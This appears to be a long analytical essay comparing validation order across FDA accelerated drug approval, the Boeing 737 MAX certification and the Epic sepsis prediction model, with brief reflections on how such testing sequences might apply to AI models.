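Accelerated approval gives up much more certainty for speed. The FDA created it in 1992, during the HIV epidemic, after patients pressed for faster access to treatment. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease once it has shown that the drug affects a surrogate measure "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and then has to run a confirmatory trial. This splits the value test into a quick version before sale and a full version afterwards.

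Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. It was the main measure in 112 of the 133 trials that Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) examined in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) explain in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* that malignant tumours rarely shrink on their own, so researchers can attribute shrinkage to the drug without a comparison group. Trials can therefore be small and quick. By August 2025, 161 US approvals had rested on trials without a comparison group, and over half of them depended on fewer than 100 patients.

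A trial of this kind can't show whether the drug helps patients live longer, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived on another treatment. A tumour can also shrink and then grow back, and side effects can kill a patient or force a break in treatment. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the association between the usual surrogate measures and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

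Accelerated approval is meant to postpone only part of the evidence on benefit, but it also leaves less evidence on safety. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach and colleagues, 2021) found that the trials behind accelerated approvals had a median of 164 patients and lasted a median of 10 months, while the confirmatory trials had a median of 520 patients. By the rule of three, a harm that appears in none of 164 patients could still affect up to about 1 in 55.

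Some of these harms have appeared after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of the actions were new warnings, but six drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it can't show how many of these actions were due to selling the drugs early.

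Mooghali and colleagues also found that the FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include a safety analysis, but on only 24 of the other 39. Perhaps more harms are found when someone has to look for them, or perhaps the FDA required safety analyses for the drugs it was already worried about.

### How often confirmation succeeds

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 indications, or particular uses of a drug, that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017 and so had more than five years of follow-up. They counted a benefit only if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Twenty indications (43%) met that standard, 19 did not, and seven had no results yet.

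The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, which ends their provisional status. At least nine indications must therefore have received regular approval without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. This is possible because the FDA accepts surrogate measures as confirmation. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among drugs with accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on survival and 28 on another surrogate, usually the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. In one case, it converted the approval even though the confirmatory trial was negative.

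Conversion removes most of the pressure to produce further evidence. Edward Cliff, the senior researcher on the study, told the American Association for Cancer Research that after conversion the FDA finds it harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug (*Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit*, 2024).

The other drugs may still be useful. A trial may be too small or too short to detect a gain in survival, and patients in the comparison group may receive the new drug later, which narrows any difference. Some patients would also value a delay in their cancer's growth even if they lived no longer. The 43% could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high, because a statistically significant improvement may be too small to matter to a patient.

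### Olaparib in ovarian cancer

A good surrogate result can mislead, as the history of olaparib shows. The drug blocks a protein that cells use to repair their DNA, and it works best on tumours whose BRCA mutations have already damaged another repair system. In December 2014, the FDA granted it accelerated approval for ovarian cancer in patients who had inherited such a mutation and had already had at least three courses of chemotherapy. The evidence was the response rate among 137 patients, all of whom took olaparib.

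The trial had no comparison group. A patient who takes olaparib may be giving up or postponing another round of chemotherapy, and a trial in which everyone takes olaparib can't measure how much she loses by doing so. The doctors running the trial also judged the tumour scans themselves, knowing what their patients were taking, but this was a less important problem. Zettler compared doctors' readings with those of independent reviewers in the trials behind 20 later cancer drugs and found no significant difference overall.

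The confirmatory trial, SOLO-3, made this comparison. It randomly assigned 266 patients, in a 2:1 ratio, to olaparib or a chemotherapy drug chosen by their doctor. Zettler reports that overall survival was worse with olaparib. The survival results were least favourable to olaparib among patients who had already had at least three courses of chemotherapy, the group covered by the approval, but that group was small enough that chance may explain the difference. AstraZeneca, which makes olaparib, voluntarily withdrew this use in 2022 and still sells the drug for other cancers.

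So the second test ended the drug's use in these patients, but only after it had been sold to them for nearly eight years. The delay varies widely. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that Avastin received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and lost it in 2011, after a confirmatory trial did not show that it extended lives. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market from 2011 to 2023, when the FDA withdrew it because the confirmatory trial had found no meaningful benefit.

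### Late and unfinished trials

The number of overdue confirmatory trials is hard to determine because the FDA's published list of cancer approvals awaiting confirmation does not separate late trials from recent ones that are on schedule. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a report from a company that sells services to the drug industry, counted 56 unconfirmed cancer indications on the list in August 2026 and 125 confirmed ones. Naci and colleagues reported that, across all diseases, nearly half of the indications granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2020 lacked completed confirmatory trials.

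The best evidence of delay comes from seven cancer indications for which Liu and colleagues found no results after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA puts the typical wait for cancer drugs at about three years, about half that.

A long wait for regular approval is a bad sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications that eventually received regular approval. The median wait was 2.15 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.70 years when it did not. Drugs that had a boxed warning at the time of accelerated approval took 4.61 years, compared with 2.90 for the rest. A large benefit usually becomes clear sooner, and a company that expects good results has a strong reason to move quickly. Drugs that remain unconfirmed after several years are therefore likely to be worse, on average,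 than all the drugs the FDA approved early. Patients who receive one of them face less certain benefits and, quite possibly, greater risks.

### What early access gained

Some of the drugs sold early have been very good, so these problems are not a decisive case against early sale. Naci and colleagues estimated what older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, gained from accelerated approval. Their study is unusually relevant to the order of validation stages because it compares early access with waiting for regular approval. It counts only patients who started treatment after accelerated approval and before regular approval, the drug's withdrawal or the end of 2020.

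About 179,000 patients received early access through 90 cancer indications. Naci and colleagues worked out how many patients took each drug for each indication, then used survival times from the clinical trials to model how long those patients would have lived with the new drug and with the older treatment. They estimated a total gain of about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months per patient on average. The additional cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion.

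Three approvals produced 68% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for the most common type of lung cancer. The other 87 indications together added about 24,000 years of life. Only 45% of patients received a drug for an indication with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received one for an indication that the maker or the FDA later withdrew. Each additional year of life cost from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

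The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. When a patient could have been taking a drug for more than one purpose, the researchers assumed the one with a survival benefit. They also used simple curves to extrapolate survival from trial results, and trial patients are often healthier than other patients. The model leaves out quality of life, which could change the result in either direction. Even so, only a very large error would remove the gain altogether, and many people would have lost years of life under a rule that made every company wait for the full value test.

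A better rule might be to allow early sale only of drugs with strong early results. Tibau and colleagues found that the odds of withdrawal were more than four times as high for drugs whose first trial had scored poorly on a European scale of clinical benefit, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.5 to 14 times. Two thirds of the trials they scored fell into the low category, so the FDA could have been much more selective and still let through many of the most promising drugs. It would probably also have held back some good ones, since not all drugs with poor scores were withdrawn.

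### Starting the confirmatory trial before approval

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before a drug receives accelerated approval. The results can still come after approval, so patients do not lose years of access, but the FDA can now prevent a company from delaying the start of the trial until it has a product to sell.

The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to use this power. The FDA will generally count a trial as under way if it has started to enrol patients, has a realistic completion date, and has made enough progress to assure the agency that it will finish on time. If the FDA requires a trial to be under way before approval, it does not intend to approve the drug until that is the case. When patients seem likely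 to drop out once they can get the drug outside the trial, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases with very few patients, or when a trial has to wait for an event such as an outbreak.

One solution is for the company to report the surrogate result early, receive accelerated approval, and continue the same trial until it knows whether patients benefit. Another is to run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease. The first approval does not cover these patients, so they have more reason to stay in the trial.

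There is some evidence that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. In the study of timing by Tibau and colleagues, cancer drugs took a median of 2.78 years to reach regular approval if the trial was under way at the start, and 5.59 years if it was not. Their work on withdrawals found a similar gap for drugs that failed, which left the market after 3.81 years if the trial was under way and 7.31 years if it was not. Part of the difference arises because a trial that starts earlier usually ends earlier. Companies may also start sooner when they have more faith in a drug, so the new rule may shorten the wait by less than these differences.

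In 2024 the FDA refused to approve odronextamab, a drug for two types of lymphoma, because the company had not begun to enrol patients in the confirmatory part of its trials. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, who then ran the agency's cancer centre, said he would withhold accelerated approval in such a case even if the drug had shown safety and efficacy. The drawback is that patients with few other options may have to wait for a useful drug while its maker organises a trial.

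The FDA still listed its guidance as a draft in May 2026, so companies did not yet have a settled definition of "underway". The 2022 law also requires companies to report progress about every six months, and gives the FDA a faster way to withdraw a drug if its maker fails to pursue the trial diligently. How strictly the FDA will use this withdrawal power matters a great deal, because a company could enrol a few patients before approval and then slow down.

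A confirmatory trial can also find harms. According to IntuitionLabs, Tazverik received accelerated approval in 2020 for a rare sarcoma and a type of lymphoma, and left the US market in June 2026. Patients in its confirmatory trial had developed new blood cancers at an increased rate, and the FDA concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. The trial was mainly a test of the drug's value, but delaying it might also have delayed the discovery of the danger.

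### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference between a drug and an AI model is that a drug is a fixed molecule. As long as the manufacturer maintains its quality, a tablet made this year contains the same substance as the tablets tested in a trial ten years ago, so the trial results still apply. An AI developer can change a model's training, instructions or safety filters in days, and an update meant to improve one kind of answer may affect many others.

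The sequence of drug trials is difficult to copy for AI because many models have a shorter working life than the trials. A phase 3 trial lasts one to four years, and confirming a cancer drug's benefit takes about three, so a developer could replace a model before a trial of that length ended. But being able to update a product also has advantages. If a drug damages the liver, its maker can lower the dose or add a warning but can't remove that property from the molecule. An AI developer may be able to correct a fault for every user at once, provided that somebody detects it and the correction does not cause another.

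Regulators also approve a drug for particular diseases, so researchers know what outcome to measure. People use a general-purpose model for homework, legal advice, programming and companionship, and no single trial could establish its benefit for all these uses. A medical tool with one job is more like a drug, and researchers have proposed trial-style phases for hospital AI.

AI testers can check for rare harms faster than drug companies can, because they can run 3,000 simulated conversations in an afternoon, whereas a drug company may need years to follow 3,000 patients. The rule of three applies to the conversations only if they are independent and resemble the ones that real users will have. A thousand versions of the same polite question provide much less evidence than a thousand independent conversations. Most drugs reach new patients gradually, as doctors prescribe them, so an early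 warning can protect later patients, but a faulty update can reach all of a model's users on the same day.

The 2022 rule would be easier to adapt than the trial phases. An insurer could refuse to extend its claims assistant to two thousand staff until the stability test had a budget, a team, a finishing date and its first results. The insurer would also need a rule, which drug companies don't have to write, on how much the developer may change the assistant before the test has to start again.

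## Product launches and the Boeing 737 MAX

Outside medicine, companies mostly choose their own order for testing a product. Many large manufacturers use some version of stage-gate, a method that the Canadian management researcher Robert Cooper developed in the 1980s after studying how new products succeed and fail. Software start-ups more often offer customers a very basic product and see who wants it. Companies using either approach look for evidence of commercial value early, which usually makes sense but can cause problems later.

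### The business case before the product

Cooper divides a project into five stages once somebody has had an idea.

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Takes a quick, cheap look at the market and the technology |
| Business case | Researches customers, defines the product, and forecasts costs and sales |
| Development | Designs and builds the product |
| Testing | Tries the product in the laboratory, in the factory and with customers |
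| Launch | Starts full production and sales |

Before each stage, senior managers hold a meeting, called a gate, to decide whether to fund that stage. The gate before development matters most because it is the last chance to stop the project before the company spends heavily. The managers have no product to test yet, so they approve a sales forecast, a description of what the product will do, and the engineers' opinion that they can build it. Stage-gate therefore starts with an estimate of value and leaves most tests of the finished product's value, stability and safety until the fourth stage.

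This order fits the cheapest-order rule, and a market study can't injure anyone. The risk comes from the business case. If it commits the company to a price, a delivery date and a list of features, the later stages may mostly check whether the product meets them.

Cooper has complained that the later gates seldom stop anything. In *Perspective: The Stage-Gate Idea-to-Launch Process* (2008), he cites a benchmarking study in which only about a third of businesses had rigorous gates throughout a project. He also describes a maker of communications equipment that added a project's expected sales to its financial plan as soon as the idea passed the first gate. After that, nobody could cancel the project, so the remaining gates were a formality. The benchmarking figure reflects how companies rated their own practice, so it doesn't measure how many bad products got through. It does suggest that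 many formally binding gates are advisory in practice. Escalation of commitment may play some part, but ordinary budgeting would be enough to explain this, since few managers want to report the loss of revenue that is already in the plan.

### Testing demand with real customers

In *The Lean Startup* (2011), Eric Ries popularised the minimum viable product, the simplest version that lets a company learn whether customers want what it plans to sell. The founder of the shoe retailer Zappos photographed shoes in local shops, put the pictures online, and bought each pair after a customer ordered it. The file-storage company Dropbox released a video of its software and counted sign-ups for its waiting list.

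Testing demand first is reasonable when the possible harm is small, reversible, quick to appear, and limited to people who chose to take part. The worst that could happen to an early Zappos customer was a late or missing pair of shoes, and the people who watched the Dropbox video hadn't yet trusted the company with any files. The approach also suits a restaurant-booking app or a new board game, but not an app that reminds heart patients to take their tablets, because a missed dose may do permanent damage.

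A company can test demand for a dangerous product by taking orders before anyone uses it. Aircraft makers routinely do this, and it puts no passengers at risk. But an order is a contract, and the seller may have to promise things about the aircraft that nobody has tested yet.

### The 2011 launch and the training promise

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed public account of such a case. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's dates and quotations come largely from company and government records, so they are more reliable than the staff's conclusions about motives.

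In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The following month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that it was hard to find a business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead. That spring, the head of American Airlines reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that the airline was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and agreed to take 100 re-engined 737s. On 30 August 2011, Boeing launched the 737 MAX with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with around $10 billion for a new aircraft.

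Boeing therefore had strong evidence of demand by January 2012, when it applied to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to certify the design. It was also offering airlines an easy change of aircraft, since pilots of the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, would not need flight simulator training to switch to the MAX. The FAA sets five levels of training for pilots switching between models, from A to E, and Boeing aimed for a requirement no higher than Level B, which a pilot can complete with a computer course and a test.

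In December 2011, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. By 2017, Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million if the training was required.

The penalty was probably not the main pressure. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken only about 7–8% of that. The promise of no simulator training also mattered to other airlines. In February 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that some customers would be unable to cope with a simulator requirement because there were too few simulators. Boeing had already announced publicly in July 2014 that pilots would not need such training, while the FAA was still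 questioning the idea and two years before the agency decided.

### How MCAS expanded

The MAX's engines were too large to fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the aircraft's nose was already high, this made it tend to rise further. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

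The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Pilots could reverse MCAS's movements with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The training goal appears repeatedly in Boeing's records from the design of the aircraft. In February 2013, an engineer proposed a computer-based check on the airspeed readings, and managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. In May, the chief project engineer listed pilot training among 14 open issues and risks, and mentioned a change that came with MCAS as one of the concerns. In June, a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes,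 emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA accepted the plan.

MCAS then became much more powerful. The original version worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. When test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's engineers proposed extending MCAS to those speeds and letting it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Senior managers approved the change on 30 March 2016. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

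In June, a test pilot noticed that MCAS was working against attempts to correct the aircraft's trim. Engineers asked whether this was a safety issue, and what a faulty sensor would do. One colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting decided that Boeing did not need to redesign the system. In August, the FAA provisionally accepted Level B training, which it thought would take about two hours. It certified the MAX in March 2017, when Boeing already had more than 3,600 orders.

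### What Boeing simulated

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, helped investigate both later crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had tested for an unwanted MCAS activation.

Boeing made an engineering simulator move the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing wanted to know how they would respond whatever the cause of the movement, so it did not simulate a cause.

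Nobody gave the simulator a false reading from the angle-of-attack sensor. That would have triggered alarms as well as MCAS. The control column would have shaken to warn of a stall, and the displays would have warned that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Pilots in the test had only one problem to recognise, so the test didn't check whether they could work out that several apparent problems had the same cause, as they would have to with a broken sensor.

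Boeing also assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It assumed they would act immediately to relieve the force on the column and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how much protection a design needs, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that Boeing's assessment did not require a second sensor. A narrow test therefore helped justify a design that depended on one sensor.

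Boeing had some evidence that its assumptions were too optimistic. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. We can't tell from one slow response how often airline pilots would be slow, but this one came from a professional test pilot, and a broken sensor would have made the task harder.

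When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it had a good opportunity to reassess the system. According to the NTSB, Boeing retested pilots' responses in a motion simulator and kept the "major" classification. However, Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor had read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stabiliser moved the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered nearly all of them before losing control.

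A different crew had experienced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The response Boeing had assumed was therefore possible, but it may have depended on someone who wasn't busy flying the aircraft.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew appear to have cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the column. They then seem to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB's chairman said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected, though the board did not judge the pilots in its recommendations.

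The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because the software made it depend on an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell airlines in the meantime. The alert was not legally required when the FAA certified the aircraft, but it was part of the approved design.

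Once the MAX was in service, the FAA required very strong evidence of danger to ground it. In December 2018, the agency estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It let airlines keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, saying that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

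### How far the promise explains the failure

The FAA certified the MAX as safe before it carried paying passengers. But Boeing made its commercial promise before certification, and that promise could have narrowed what the safety review examined. Boeing staff might have avoided questions whose answers would have forced the company to break the promise, or described the aircraft in a way that discouraged the FAA from asking them.

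The minutes from June 2013 are good evidence that staff tried to limit the regulator's questions, because they record training and certification as the reasons for playing down MCAS. An international team of aviation regulators later concluded that FAA engineers would probably have required a formal paper on MCAS if they had fully understood it. The team thought such a paper would have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The MAX programme produced 88 of these papers, none specifically about MCAS.

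Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had described it as new. It also said it had told regulators about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded MCAS operate on certification flights. The committee accepts that the FAA received a lot of information, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a limited modification, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely.

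When Boeing settled a criminal case with the Justice Department in January 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the expansion of MCAS. The group was responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

The promise is a weaker explanation for the missing sensor test. In the exchanges about faulty sensors that the committee quotes, the engineers mention neither training nor Southwest. They seem to have believed that MCAS would shut down or that pilots would cope, and they could have made the same mistake on an aircraft sold without such a promise. Boeing told the NTSB that it used its four assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and the FAA's guidance supported them. A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The agency was partly judging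 its own work, but if the review was right, the regulations allowed too narrow a test.

Delegation is another possible explanation. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees checked compliance on the agency's behalf. The FAA initially kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated their final approval in December 2016 and January 2017. Similar weaknesses had already affected Boeing's 787, which the FAA certified and then grounded in 2013 after battery fires. The NTSB found poor oversight and flawed safety assumptions. The 787 was an all-new aircraft, so these failures can happen without a promise to match an older model's training.

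Delegation can't be separated entirely from commercial pressure, though. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure". Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests of the aircraft's electronics in 2012 to save money. Some of this probably affected which questions people felt able to raise.

Design error and delegation probably explain why MCAS kept its single sensor, and the promise probably helps explain why pilots knew so little about the system. Either problem would have mattered less without the other. Boeing was counting on pilots to correct an unwanted activation within seconds, but its training goal gave it a strong reason not to teach them about MCAS. A second sensor would have made their response less important, and simulator practice might have prepared them for the alarms.

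Boeing could have run a fuller test by feeding a false sensor reading into the simulator it was already using. It also had a safer design, a version of MCAS built for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the column. Because the MAX had to pass certification, a more serious hazard classification would probably have forced Boeing to adopt some of these features. That would have delayed the MAX but hardly ended it. Boeing might not have accepted a bad test result, though, since it had already seen the ten-second response and kept its design.

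### Changes since the crashes

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main one was to have Boeing reassess any failure on the MAX for which it had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, this time including every alarm the failure could set off. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners, develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and require cockpit systems that help crews see which action is most urgent. The NTSB is not a regulator, so it could not order any of this.

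Congress made some of these ideas law in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical design feature, it must itself review the assumptions about human behaviour. The law also gives the FAA more control over which company employees can act on its behalf, and forbids managers from interfering with their work.

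The FAA had allowed the MAX to fly again a month earlier. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show a high angle. Pilots also have to train in a simulator. Boeing had recommended this training in January 2020, eight years after promising Southwest that its pilots wouldn't need it.

Commercial commitments still affected certification after the 2020 law. The law gave the FAA two years before it could no longer certify an airliner without a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner that lacked one, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding it to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. As the deadline approached, the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified, and airlines had ordered hundreds of them. In December 2022, Congress exempted both but required Boeing to add a further check on the angle of attack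 and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit. That argument is reasonable, but it was much stronger because airlines were already flying hundreds of earlier versions of the MAX.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to pressure employees who represented the FAA. However, the company still controlled those employees' pay and job security, which left room for retaliation.

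The new rules focused on design, but the next serious failure came from production. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. This was a failure of stability, since the aircraft did not match the design the FAA had approved. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until Boeing improved its quality control.

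## Hospital AI and the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018 inside records software that American hospitals had already bought. Hundreds of hospitals had the model before researchers published the first large independent test in 2021. Epic released a second version in 2022, which spread in much the same way but turned out to be considerably better. Comparing the two versions shows more about the effect of test order than studying a single failure would.

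### How the model reached hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), intensive care doctor Tom Valley says it is hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

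The Epic model takes data from a patient's electronic record and calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression. This method adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, keeping the weights small so that the model doesn't fit the quirks of its training data. The use of antibiotics as an input later became a problem.

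Epic tested the model itself before selling it. The company used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and gave customers accuracy figures from three sites. Tech Brew (2021) reported Epic's position that each organisation should validate and tune the model before using it. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

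The University of Michigan's health system was one of those customers. Karandeep Singh, a researcher there, became curious about such products after the health system asked him to chair a committee on its uses of machine learning. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the health system had a licence for the sepsis model, which Epic told customers was highly accurate, but nobody independent had checked that claim.

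Hospitals had good reasons to want the model. Federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates, and the model used data they already held and software their staff already knew. Epic mainly measured accuracy, which is only a surrogate for value, because a correct prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it sooner than they would have anyway. The case is therefore not a clear example of a value test followed by a safety test. Hospitals committed to the model before there was independent evidence on its value, stability or safety.

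### Measuring a warning system

The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 3, and three patients without it score 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, and the patient with sepsis scores higher in every pair except 3 against 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

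The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. At that threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis. The table scales the results of the first Michigan study to 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
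| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 22/66, or 33%, and the positive predictive value is 22/181, or 12%. Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is, so a hospital where sepsis is more common can get more reliable alerts without a better model. If twice as many patients had sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise to about 23%.

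### The first outside validation

In June 2021, Singh and his colleagues published their retrospective study of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adult patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. AUROC measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients, not how often its alerts are right, so Tech Brew misinterpreted the figure when it said the model was correct only 63% of the time. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

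The researchers also estimated how much the alerts added to what doctors were already doing. In 183 cases, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. These made up 7% of all sepsis cases, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. Epic viewed this number more favourably, pointing out in a reply reported by Healthcare IT News that doctors might otherwise have missed these 183 patients. Both readings are fair, and which one to prefer depends on how much time staff lose to the other alerts.

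Epic also objected that the analysis ignored the tuning that should come before real use. It told Fierce Healthcare that Michigan's threshold was relatively low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Tuning addresses only part of the criticism, because a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC.

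Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that a model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. His team used a definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. He told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

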